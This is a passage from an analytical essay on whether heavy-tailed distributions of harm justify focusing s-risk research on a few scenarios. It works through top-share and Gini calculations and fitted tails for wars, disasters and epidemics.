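# Choosing which risks to study when harm is heavy-tailed: a small share of all risks, or a few specific scenarios

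## The question and the terms it needs

Many kinds of harm are heavy-tailed. Most wars and floods, for example, are small next to the largest ones, which account for much of the total damage. Some people who must choose which catastrophes to study infer from this that a few rare scenarios hold most of the expected harm, and therefore that research should concentrate on those few. Each step needs a further premise, because it does not follow from the heavy tail alone. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, who write about preventing extreme suffering, worked through much of the problem around 2020. Anyone with more possible catastrophes to consider than researchers to study them could make the same inference, whether the subject is war, natural disaster or pandemic disease.

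### S-risks, expected harm and the risk space

An s-risk (short for "suffering risk") is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Definitions vary a little. Max Daniel, in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, spoke of large-scale severe suffering in the far future. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines the scale relative to the long-term future as a whole. Suffering could reach this scale because the future may contain vastly more sentient beings than exist now. The Center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) identifies space colonisation, by humans or by misaligned artificial intelligence, as one major route.

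The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts s-risks by how they would come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when a future civilisation forces enormous numbers of digital minds to do its computing, or runs simulations so detailed that the creatures inside them suffer. Agential s-risks involve intended harm, for example by a sadistic dictator who cannot be removed from power, a regime bent on retribution, or AI systems that inflict suffering as a tactic in a conflict with one another. Natural s-risks arise without any agent, and the standard example is animal life on other planets that suffers as wild animals do on Earth. These mechanisms are quite different, and the definition of an s-risk sets a minimum amount of suffering but doesn't specify how many different risks meet it.

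Nobody knows which of these will happen, if any, so comparisons between them use expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability and summed over the ways it could occur. If scenario i has probability pᵢ and would contain harm hᵢ, the total is

H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Ranking scenarios by severity alone can mislead, because expected harm also depends on probability. A scenario with a probability of one half and a harm of 1,000 units contributes 500 units of expected harm. One with a probability of 1 in 100 and a harm of 1 million units contributes 10,000. A third has the largest harm, 1 billion units, but its probability is 1 in 100 million, so it contributes only 10.

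The risk space is the set that the sum runs over. It contains every scenario, or every source of harm, under consideration, including those that nobody has described yet. Phrases such as "the worst one percent" refer to shares of this set, so they have no definite meaning until somebody decides what its members are.

### What a heavy tail is

Suppose two regions each suffer ten floods in a century. In the first, the damage in millions is 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. In the second, it is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 70. Both lists total 100 and average 10. The worst flood in the first region did 12 percent of the damage, hardly more than any other. The worst in the second did 70 percent, while a typical flood there caused 2 or 3 million in damage.

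A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. Whether they are depends on how fast the chance of exceeding a given size falls as the size grows. In the usual model, the Pareto distribution or power law, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ, where a is the tail index. A lower a means a heavier tail. Suppose floods do 10 million of damage on average. If damage follows a thin-tailed exponential distribution, about 1 flood in 22,000 does more than 100 million of damage and about 1 in 485 million does more than 200 million. If it follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, about 1 in 164 and 1 in 465 do. Doubling the threshold therefore makes such a flood about 22,000 times rarer in the exponential case, but less than three times rarer in the Pareto case.

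"Fat-tailed" means the same as "heavy-tailed" here. *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, from the economics research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), summarizes work there by Roger Cooke and Daan Nieboer. Its examples include flood damage, crop losses, natural disasters and hospital bills. People have recorded all of these harms many times, unlike the futures that a researcher on s-risks has to rank.

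### Events, scenarios and sources

Harm can be heavy-tailed across events, scenarios or sources, and it is easy to draw conclusions about one of these from evidence about another. Events are the repeated outcomes of one process, such as the wars of the last two centuries with their death tolls. A scenario is one specific way the future could go. A source of harm is a category of cause, such as factory farming or war, that can operate in many scenarios. The best data are about events, but choosing what to study means choosing among scenarios or sources.

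A toy model shows why the data do not carry over. Suppose every war begins as the same border clash with 1,000 deaths. At each stage it either ends, with probability 0.6, or doubles in size, with probability 0.4. The chance of at least k doublings is 0.4ᵏ, and the death toll after k doublings is 1,000 × 2ᵏ. So the chance that a war reaches at least x times its starting size falls as x to the power of −1.32 (the logarithm of 0.4 divided by the logarithm of 2), which is a power law with a fairly heavy tail. The average war kills 3,000 people. About 1 war in 100 doubles at least five times. Those wars account for 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the expected deaths, because each doubling multiplies the probability by 0.4 and the size by 2. About 1 war in 9,500 kills more than a million people.

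Harm in this example is heavy-tailed, yet there are no specific scenarios to single out for study, because all the wars have the same cause and start the same way. The worst one percent differ from the rest only in lasting longer. It would be more useful to study the chance that a war grows instead of ending, which is 0.4 for every war. Lowering it to 0.35 would reduce the average toll from 3,000 to about 2,170.

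Real wars are less uniform, but escalation seems to matter a great deal in them too. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) attributes Richardson's Law, the statistical pattern in the frequency and severity of interstate wars over the past 200 years, to the way conflicts grow. The same dynamics make the eventual size of a civil war very hard to forecast, even once it is under way. The worst wars may then differ from the rest mainly in how far they escalated. Some kinds of war may escalate more readily than others, and an analyst could then list them, but the list would have to come from evidence about kinds of war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses casualty counts and the intervals between large wars, which do not show how any war began.

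The record also contains little data on the worst events. *How bad could a war get*, a review of this literature on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that battle deaths per war plausibly follow a power law, but that few analyses have compared the power law with other distributions. It is hard to know what the tail looks like beyond the wars that have happened, and the reviewers propose addressing this with theory about what drives war. So even for familiar kinds of events, extrapolating from the recorded cases to the worst possible ones requires an account of causes.

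Expected harm can also be concentrated in one scenario without being concentrated in one source. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that civilisation spreads through the galaxy in a form that contains 10,000 units of suffering, and a 99 percent chance of a future with 10 units. The first scenario holds 91 percent of the expected harm. If its suffering comes in equal parts from twenty unrelated practices, each accounts for only a twentieth of that harm, and someone who knows that the scenario dominates still does not know which practice to study. Conversely, a thousand scenarios might be about equally bad while one practice causes four fifths of the suffering in each.

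Baumann noticed this distinction. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* he asks about scenarios, meaning states of the world at a given point, such as after civilisation has settled down. A state includes which values have power, how much the main actors cooperate and what technology they have. He assigns each state the suffering we would expect from it given what we know now. War is one of his reference cases for how often extremes dominate in general, and he finds fairly strong evidence that it has a heavy tail. But he finds little evidence that extremes dominate among present human-caused sources of suffering. Factory farming is the obvious candidate for the largest source, but industrial fishing, insect farming and the incidental killing of animals may be comparable.

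In a footnote he adds that sources and scenarios differ but are "plausibly highly correlated", since today's sources of suffering are the scenarios that an altruist of the past would have been trying to foresee. The correlation is strong when each bad future has one main cause, and it weakens when a future has many causes. He uses wars only as a starting point for estimates about the future, which is reasonable.

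### Baumann and Vinding on the worst cases

On 31 January 2020, Baumann (2020), in *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, discussed bets on hypotheses under which a person's efforts would matter far more than usual, and connected them with the question of whether extreme outcomes dominate calculations of expected value. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* takes up that question directly. It is undated, but Vinding cites it in an essay that the Center for Reducing Suffering's *s-risks Archives* list under 25 November 2020, so it existed by then. It is probably older than 21 October, because Baumann mentions "my analysis of this question" and its moderate result in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), published that day.

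Under what Baumann called the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis, the worst outcomes account for most of the expected suffering. In one version, the worst one percent accounts for more than half of it. If the hypothesis is true, he wrote, "it pays to think about specific scenarios and how to prevent them"; if it is false, robust strategies that do some good in many scenarios are better. This is close to the inference under examination, but Baumann withdraws much of it in his first footnote. Somebody can accept the hypothesis and still prefer robust strategies, because bets on particular scenarios overlook failures that nobody has thought of. Baumann credits Vinding with this point. The text is undated, so the footnote may have been written before Vinding's essay or added later.

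In the Center for Reducing Suffering essay *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding assumes a very heavy tail for the sake of argument and asks what follows. His main distinction is between relative narrowness, a focus on a small percentage of the risk space, and absolute narrowness, a focus on a small number of risks. A heavy tail can support the first without the second, because a small percentage of the risk space can still contain a large number of risks. For most of the essay he doesn't distinguish sources of risk from scenarios, but this point applies to both.

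Vinding responds to the view that efforts should go to "a few rare scenarios where things go very wrong", which he quotes without attribution, saying only that people sometimes suggest it. The strong version of this view may have been expressed mostly in conversation. The closest published claim is a premise in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, that large fractions of expected future suffering come from "a relatively small set of factors" which people alive now can influence. That premise is about factors, though, and one factor can be at work in a great many scenarios. The guide discusses both targeted and broad approaches and leaves open which of them deep uncertainty favours.

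A milder view is easy to confuse with the one Vinding attacks. Baumann calls it worst-case focus and explains it with three futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one in which an s-risk has come about. He argues that the gap between the second and the third is far larger than the gap between the first and the second, so preventing the third does the most good even after allowing for its lower probability. The third future includes every way an s-risk could come about, whether there are two or two thousand, so a person can hold this view without having an opinion about how many scenarios deserve study.

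Baumann and Vinding give similar practical advice. Baumann recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes, and Vinding asks for at least considerable weight on a broad approach. They mainly left an argument in pieces, which has to be put together before anyone can test it.

### The steps of the inference

The argument from "harms are heavy-tailed" to "study these few scenarios" needs four premises. The heavy tail is directly relevant only to the first, and only if it is in the distribution of scenarios or sources.

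1. **Concentration.** A small share of the risk space holds most of the expected harm. Some heavy-tailed distributions have this property and others fall well short of it, depending on the tail index.
2. **A small count.** The share contains only a few members. One percent of a risk space with 200 members is two risks, and one percent of a space with 50,000 is 500.
3. **Effort that should follow harm.** An hour of research does more good when it goes to the scenarios that hold the most expected harm. Baumann doubts that this holds in general: some futures may contain so much suffering because suffering is hard to prevent in them, and he sees as much reason to favour tractable scenarios as terrible ones.
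4. **A ranking that can be known.** Researchers can tell beforehand which scenarios belong at the top. Vinding thinks it quite possible that the worst sources of future suffering are ones that now receive little weight, or that nobody has yet imagined.

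## How much of the expected harm lies in the worst outcomes

Testing the claim that a small share of outcomes holds most of the expected harm requires specifying how small the share is and how much counts as most. Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* does this with two measures that economists apply to incomes, the top share and the Gini coefficient. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same distribution.

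### Baumann's tests

To calculate the top share, we rank the possible futures from worst to least bad and take them from the top until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction p. The top share is the expected suffering in those futures divided by the expected suffering in all possible futures. "The worst 1 percent" therefore means the worst futures with a combined probability of 1 in 100, however many there are.

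The extreme outcome dominance hypothesis then becomes a claim about the top share. Besides the version with more than half of the expected suffering in the worst 1 percent of outcomes, Baumann suggests one with more than 80 percent in the worst 5 percent, and he admits that both thresholds are arbitrary. Alternatively, the hypothesis could mean a Gini coefficient close to 1, "say, at least 0.75". If S(p) is the top share of the worst fraction p, the Gini coefficient is

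G = 2 × (the area under S(p) as p runs from 0 to 1) − 1

If all outcomes are equally bad, the worst tenth accounts for a tenth of the harm and so on, so the area is one half and G is 0. Both the area and G are 1 when a vanishingly small fraction of outcomes accounts for all the harm. Baumann gives a G of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income, so this test requires harm to be distributed more unequally than the world's incomes.

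### Two distributions worked through

Suppose harm follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a and smallest value m. The chance of exceeding x is (m/x)ᵃ, so the worst fraction p begins at h = m × p^(−1/a). If a is above 1, the average of the whole distribution is a/(a−1) times m. The part above h is also Pareto with the same index, so its average is a/(a−1) times h. The top share is p times the ratio of these two averages, which comes to

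S(p) = p × h/m = p^((a−1)/a)

The Gini coefficient is 1/(2a−1). With a = 1.5, for instance, the worst 1 percent hold the cube root of 0.01, or 22 percent.

Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of harm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An outcome one standard deviation above the median is e^σ times as bad as the median, or about 7 times when σ is 2. To find the top share, weight each outcome by its harm. The weighting moves the bell curve up by σ standard deviations and leaves its width unchanged. If the worst fraction p begins z standard deviations above the old centre, it begins only z − σ above the new one, so

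S(p) = Φ(σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the worst 1 percent z is 2.33, and for the worst 5 percent it is 1.64. The Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. These formulas give the following figures (own arithmetic).

| Distribution of harm | Gini coefficient | Held by worst 1% | Held by worst 5% |
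|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin tail) | 0.50 | 6% | 20% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% | 37% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| Pareto, a = 1.16 (the "80/20 rule") | 0.76 | 53% | 66% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% | 76% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |
| Pareto, a = 1.05 | 0.91 | 80% | 87% |

Baumann lists the lognormal with σ = 2 among the most plausible examples of a distribution that would support his hypothesis. It easily passes the Gini test but fails both top-share tests, because the Gini coefficient depends on inequality throughout the distribution, not only at the top. The milder half of outcomes hold only 2 percent of the harm, which raises the coefficient. The worst 1 percent hold 37 percent, and the outcomes in between hold most of the harm. In a Pareto distribution with the same Gini coefficient (an index of about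 1.09), the worst 1 percent hold 67 percent.

A lognormal distribution passes the Gini test when σ is at least 1.63, the 1 percent test when σ is above 2.33, and the 5 percent test when σ is above 2.49. A Pareto distribution passes the Gini test when its index is at most 1.17, the 1 percent test when it is below 1.18, and the 5 percent test when it is below 1.08. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 is heavy-tailed by any standard but fails all three tests. The argument for studying a few scenarios depends on how much of the harm comes from the worst outcomes, so the top share is the better test of it.

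As *a* falls towards 1, the share of expected harm in the worst 1 percent of outcomes, or in any other fixed top fraction, rises towards 100 percent. When *a* is 1 or below, the average is infinite and neither Pareto formula applies. Many estimates for real catastrophes are in that range.

### The tail of war

Past wars show how concentrated harm can get, though they are only an analogy for future scenarios. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a claim known as Richardson's Law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which counts battle deaths. He estimated the size at which the power law starts and its exponent, then compared the fit with simulated data. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle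 deaths looked like random draws from a power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), with Clauset as first author, still uses this estimate.

The exponent of 1.53 measures how fast the probability density, the chance of a war of about size x, falls as x grows. The tail index measures how fast the chance of a war larger than x falls. That chance falls more slowly, and its exponent is one lower, at 0.53. Using 1.53 in the Pareto formula would put 20 percent of expected deaths in the worst 1 percent of wars, which is far too low.

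*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, covers a much longer period, with 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, and estimated its shape parameter ξ, the reciprocal of the tail index. Their estimates of ξ range from 1.50 to 1.59, depending mostly on whether they scaled past deaths up to today's population, so the tail index is between 0.63 and 0.67. Because ancient death tolls are unreliable, they repeated the fit 100,000 times, each time deleting up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random. ξ stayed well above 1 in more than 99 percent of these trials, and fell below 1 only when most of the deleted conflicts were among the most extreme, such as the two world wars.

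Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted power laws to several public databases. They reported density exponents, so the last column shows each exponent minus one.

| Deaths from | Period | Fitted above | Density exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts (PRIO database) | 1946–2008 | 1,000 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Wars (Correlates of War) | 1816–2007 | 3,000 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
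| Battles (Uppsala database) | 1989–2014 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Earthquakes | 1900–2013 | 1,000 | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| Storms | 1900–2013 | 100 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Wildfires | 1900–2013 | 50 | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 1900–2013 | 100 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| All disasters | 1900–2013 | 5,000 | 1.48 | 0.48 |

These fits are weaker evidence than Clauset's, because Chatterjee and Chakrabarti report neither a test of fit nor a comparison with other distributions. The fits also use different units. The 1,957 entries in the PRIO row probably each cover one year of a conflict, since *Escalation dynamics* found only about 320 conflicts in a later version of that database.

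The tail index can change a great deal with the choice of unit. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts the density exponent for events within individual wars at around 2.5. An exponent of 2.5 corresponds to a tail index of 1.5, at which the worst 1 percent of events account for 22 percent of deaths. Deaths are therefore much more concentrated across wars than across the clashes within a typical war.

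With an index below 1, expected deaths would be infinite if wars had no maximum size, but no war can kill more people than are alive. If wars follow Clauset's fit up to a hard limit of 8 billion deaths, the worst 1 percent of wars above his threshold would account for 92 percent of expected deaths, and the worst 5 percent for 98 percent. With a limit of 100 million, the figures are 57 and 87 percent (own arithmetic). Both cases pass Baumann's top-share tests, which makes war one of the best cases for focusing on the few largest events. But the share held by the worst 1 percent varies from 57 to 92 percent depending on the assumed limit, which no war has reached.

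Cirillo and Taleb accounted for the ceiling by transforming the data so that the ceiling moves to infinity, fitting the tail, and transforming back. This gives an average they call the shadow mean, which includes wars larger than any on record. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. On this model, the historical average leaves out about half of the expected harm.

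### Disasters and epidemics

The costs of disasters show a similar pattern. In *The Long Tail of Disaster*, Downey ranked the 125 costliest disasters on a Wikipedia list and found that doubling the rank roughly halves the cost, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1. A lognormal fitted to the same list predicts that 1 disaster in 1,000 costs more than $500 billion, while Downey gives the figure as 16 in 1,000. But only one disaster on the list exceeds $500 billion, Chernobyl at $775 billion, so the comparison is weak evidence about the extreme tail.

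Downey's earthquake data are much better. Among roughly 800,000 earthquakes in Southern California, about 1,800 per million reached magnitude 4, while a lognormal model of their energy predicts 33 per million. He got a good fit with a log-t model, a mixture of lognormals with different spreads. Its tail is heavier than that of any Pareto distribution, so if harm followed this distribution with no upper limit, its average would be infinite. But beyond the range of the data, the model predicts an earthquake above magnitude 8 every 43 years, while the U.S. Geological Survey forecasts one every 522 years. Downey notes that his model's margin of error includes the official figure.

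Most of the dispute over epidemics comes from one table in Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). It lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for 39 percent of all the deaths, and together with the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu it accounts for 74 percent (own arithmetic from their central estimates). For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, which is a tail index of 0.62. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the index could be slightly above 1. The table counts only 133,500 deaths from Covid-19 because the pandemic was a few months old at the time.

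Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the table and found that a lognormal with σ = 3.58, cut off below 1,000 deaths, fits all of it well. Samples simulated from this lognormal reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. In Corral's tests, a power law does as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. He stresses that a lognormal always has a finite average, so the data don't establish that the average is infinite.

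The disagreement matters much more for statistical theory than for concentration. Under Corral's lognormal, the worst 1 percent of epidemics account for 88 percent of the expected deaths. More than half of the expected deaths in this model come from epidemics that kill over 13 billion people, which is physically impossible. If the model stops at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion, the worst 1 percent account for 74 percent (own arithmetic). In both cases, epidemics pass the 1 percent test without a power law.

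### Steeper declines further out

In several fits, the tail gets thinner as the events get larger. Corral's estimated index for epidemics is 0.34 for those above 33,000 deaths and keeps rising as he raises the threshold, a pattern that a lognormal would also produce. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* puts the frequency of catastrophes that kill 0.1 percent of a population at 0.08 a year, those that kill 1 percent at 0.02 and those that kill 10 percent at 0.002. The decline corresponds to an index of 0.6 between the first two sizes, close to the estimates for wars, and to an index of 1 between the last two.

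An index of 1 would still imply high concentration if harm could grow without limit. But among catastrophes that kill at least 1 percent of a population, the worst can kill at most 100 times as many people as the mildest. If the chance of exceeding a given death rate is inversely proportional to that rate, up to 100 percent, the worst 1 percent of these catastrophes account for only 15 percent of the expected deaths and the worst 5 percent for 39 percent (own arithmetic). Concentration is similarly limited in any category with a high minimum harm, unless its maximum is vastly higher. S-risks have a high minimum, so a heavy tail across all futures need not mean that a few s-risks dominate the rest.

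The largest wars may also be rarer than a power law would suggest. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 and measures the deaths in each year as a fraction of world population. The tail falls much faster above about 0.1 percent a year than below it. A Pareto distribution fitted to just under half of the years gives an annual chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 8,000, but fitting it to only the 32 worst years gives about 1 in 100 billion.

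The post describes the damage as "very concentrated in the most severe" conflicts because 98.8 percent of it comes from years in which at least 0.01 percent of the world's population died, but 77 percent of all years meet that threshold. The highest death rate in any year is 0.99 percent of the population and the average is 0.09 percent, so the worst 1 percent of years can account for at most 11 percent of the total. The worst 5 percent account for between a third and 55 percent (own arithmetic). Measured by year, conflict fails both of Baumann's top-share tests.

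Some of this comes from the method. A long war's deaths are spread over many years, and one year can include many wars, so yearly totals are less unequal than the sizes of wars. The records for earlier centuries are also very incomplete, and the author corrected them with a rough guess by Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue. The correction multiplies the deaths recorded for 1400 by 25 and those for 1700 by 10, which moves the worst years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War. I would not put much weight on the precise extinction estimates, but the ceiling on annual deaths is a real reason for the tail to steepen.

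According to *Escalation dynamics*, civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, which limits their final size, while interstate wars remain at risk of escalating further. A single index for all armed conflict therefore mixes a thinner tail with a heavier one.

### Why recorded top shares come out too low

When harm is heavy-tailed, dividing the deaths in the worst 1 percent of recorded events by total recorded deaths underestimates the true share on average, sometimes by a wide margin. Taleb and Douady (2014) showed this bias for heavy-tailed data in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*. They simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, where the true share of the worst 1 percent is 66 percent. The estimates averaged 41 percent in samples of 1,000 observations, 54 percent in samples of 100,000, and only 61 percent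 even in samples of 100 million.

This happens because a very large new event adds the same amount to the worst events' total and to the overall total, so it moves the ratio towards 1 but never past it. Samples that include such an event therefore overstate the ratio by less than samples without one understate it. Averaging many small samples doesn't remove the error, and dividing one large sample into regions or periods makes it worse.

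Historical records of war have a few hundred entries at most, so they are very prone to this bias. Taleb and Douady criticise Steven Pinker for relying on an "80:2 rule", under which 2 percent of wars caused almost 80 percent of the deaths. Their criticism implies that, if the power law holds, deaths are even more concentrated than this. Hurricanes show how quickly a record can become outdated. RFF notes that the costliest hurricane in the United States before 2005 was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars, and that Katrina then cost $91 billion.

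Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the tail index first and calculating the top share from it. Uncertainty about the index raises the estimated share. If the index is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the expected share of harm from the worst 1 percent is 30 percent, compared with 22 percent at the midpoint of 1.5 (own arithmetic). But their method assumes that the power law continues beyond the largest recorded event, and the fits with a steeper decline give reason to doubt this.

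### From past disasters to future suffering

Besides wars, Baumann drew on natural disasters and crime for his starting estimate, and concluded that common sense gives moderate support to a focus on worst cases. Part of his evidence is that police forces spend a significant fraction, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes, and that few people worry about an earthquake that would kill half the population. This behavior is weak evidence about where the harm lies, since people may neglect extreme disasters only because they have never seen one. The measured tails of wars and epidemics support the view that harm is concentrated in the worst cases more strongly than his word "moderately" suggests, at least when the unit is a whole war or a whole epidemic.

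Baumann then asks whether future suffering differs from these cases. One reason to expect it to be more concentrated is that most futures contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, which leaves room for outcomes many orders of magnitude worse. He replies that wars and crimes also span many orders of magnitude. Another reason is that researchers have identified specific ways extreme suffering could arise, such as threats between powerful agents. Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale, and points out that people can tell similar stories about a third world war. Uncertainty about which models are right could favour bets on extreme cases, but it can also even out the estimates for different futures, so he finds its overall effect unclear.

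Baumann's answer also depends on when suffering is measured. The amount measured after the fact would depend on how every large uncertainty turned out, including how big the universe is and whether we live in a simulation. He thinks extreme outcomes are more likely to dominate the distribution of those amounts, but he doubts that this distribution is the most useful one for deciding what to do, so he uses the expected suffering in each state of the world instead.

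Suppose the future is equally likely to be cooperative, with 10 units of suffering, or full of conflict, with 30. Suppose also a 1 percent chance that the universe contains a million times more beings than we think, which would multiply either figure by a million. The worst 1 percent of outcomes then hold practically all of the expected suffering. But this chance raises expected suffering by the same factor in both futures, so the conflict future still holds 75 percent of the total and the cooperative one 25 percent. The extreme concentration comes entirely from the size of the universe, which nobody can change.

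Baumann suggests modelling future suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict and which values have power. This leads to a lognormal distribution, the one he prefers, though he leaves open the size of σ, which determines how heavy the tail is. He sees no strong reason under this distribution to depart from his moderate starting estimate, so he advises devoting a significant fraction of resources to worst cases.

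Baumann doubts that the expected suffering in different world states spans more than about six orders of magnitude, and he offers this as a reason to doubt that the worst outcomes dominate. If that range covers 95 percent of the probability, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1 percent hold 88 percent of the expected suffering. If it covers 99.9 percent, σ is about 2.1 and they hold 41 percent (own arithmetic). The worst outcomes could therefore still account for a large share of expected suffering within the range he accepts.

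The worst outcomes also account for more of the expected suffering when more factors are involved. Suppose each factor triples the suffering when it is one standard deviation worse than its median. With four independent factors, σ is 2.2 and the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for 45 percent of the expected suffering. With five, σ is 2.5 and the share rises to 55 percent. But the factors may not be independent. If cruel values and violent conflict tend to occur together, σ is larger and so is the share.

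## Why a small share of the risks can still be a large number

Even if the worst 1 percent of the risk space holds more than half of the expected harm, anyone who wants to study it still has to know how many risks it contains. That number determines whether a focus that is narrow in Vinding's relative sense is also narrow in his absolute sense.

### Incomes, fortunes and words

Vinding compares future suffering with three unequal distributions. By his figures, the top 1 percent of earners in the United States received about 6 percent of all income in 2019, the top 7 percent received 25 percent, and the top 20 percent received roughly half. American wealth in 2007 was much more concentrated. The richest 1 percent owned 35 percent of it, the next 4 percent owned 27 percent, and the poorest 60 percent owned less than 5 percent. His most extreme case is the Brown Corpus, a collection of about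 a million words of American English text. The word "the" makes up about 7 percent of it and "of" another 3.5 percent. Just 135 different words, or 0.27 percent of the vocabulary, make up half of the text.

Vinding first concludes that people who want to reduce suffering can pay less attention to risks that contain little of it in expectation. Similarly, a tax collector with few staff could ignore the poorest 60 percent of the population and miss little of the wealth. But that still leaves many risks. The richest 1 percent of Americans number more than three million, and they made their money in many different industries. Even if suffering were as concentrated as word frequencies, which are far more concentrated than wealth, a plan to prevent 135 different sources of it would still be broad.

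His income figure of 6 percent is too low. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman 2026) puts the top 1 percent's share of the income reported on tax returns in 2019 at 17.6 percent, or 21.1 percent with capital gains. *Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (Auten and Splinter 2019) compares three estimates for 2014, which range from 13.1 to 21.5 percent. The two teams disagree because a large part of national income never appears on a tax return, so they have to make assumptions about who received it. Their estimates for 2019 are 19 and 14 percent before tax, and 15 and 9 percent after taxes and transfers, according to Brookings' guide to the dispute, *Measuring income inequality*.

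The correction helps Vinding's argument, because his income figures describe a distribution that is hardly fat-tailed. They almost exactly match an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. In an exponential distribution, the top fraction p holds p × (1 + ln(1/p)) of the total, which is 6 percent for the top 1 percent, 26 percent for the top 7 percent and 52 percent for the top 20 percent (own arithmetic). If the top 1 percent receive 14 to 21 percent of income, income is a proper example of a fat-tailed distribution, and their share is still much less than half.

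His wealth figures are heavy-tailed and very close to a lognormal distribution with a σ of 2, in which the top 1 percent hold 37 percent of the wealth, the next 4 percent hold 27 percent and the bottom 60 percent hold 4 percent. By our calculation, the richest 2.3 percent in that distribution own half of all wealth. In the United States in 2007, that 2.3 percent would have been about 7 million people.

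The number of words that make up half of English text is also only a typical figure. Powers's *Applications and Explanations of Zipf's Law* reports that the 150 most frequent words usually account for about half of a corpus, but the number varies a lot with the size of the corpus, its vocabulary and the kind of text.

These examples show that a small share can be a large number, so a heavy tail does not imply that only a few risks are important. They do not show that there are many important s-risks. The United States has more than 300 million people and the Brown Corpus has about 50,000 different words, but nobody knows how many s-risks there are. If there were 300, 0.27 percent of them would be less than one risk.

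### How many risks hold half the harm

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the word ranked i appears about 1/i times as often as the most frequent word. The disaster costs in Downey's list follow a similar pattern, roughly halving each time the rank doubles.

Suppose the expected harms of N risks follow this rule, so that the risk ranked i has a weight of 1/i. The first k risks then have a combined weight of

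1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k ≈ ln k + 0.577

They hold half of the total when

ln k + 0.577 = ½ × (ln N + 0.577)

Solving for k gives

k ≈ 0.75 × √N

The exact number of risks needed to reach half of the harm is 8 out of 100 (the first 7 fall just short, with 49.98 percent), 75 out of 10,000 and 749 out of 1,000,000 (own derivation). These are 8 percent, 0.75 percent and 0.075 percent of the list. Each time the list becomes 100 times longer, the share that holds half of the harm becomes about ten times smaller, but the number of risks in it becomes about ten times larger. The list of a million risks is therefore the most concentrated by share, but covering half of its harm would take by far the longest research agenda. The formula also fits Vinding's example fairly well, predicting 168 words for a vocabulary of 50,000, compared with the actual 135.

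With weights of 1/i, each risk's share of the harm shrinks as the list grows. The first risk accounts for 19 percent of the harm in a list of 100, 10 percent in a list of 10,000 and 7 percent in a list of a million. Powers notes that the sum of 1/i grows without limit, so Zipf's law cannot hold for a vocabulary that grows forever.

The result is very different if the weights fall faster. If the weights are 1/i², their sum never exceeds 1.645, however long the list, so the first risk always holds at least 61 percent of the harm. If the weights are 1/i^s and the list is unlimited, the first risk holds more than half of the harm only when s is above about 1.73, because the sum is then less than 2. With an s of 1.5, the first risk holds 38 percent and the first two hold 52 percent. With an s of 1.1, it takes the first 580 risks to reach half (own derivation). The number of risks that hold half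 of the harm is therefore very sensitive to the exponent, which nobody has measured for s-risks.

### What the tail index implies about the count

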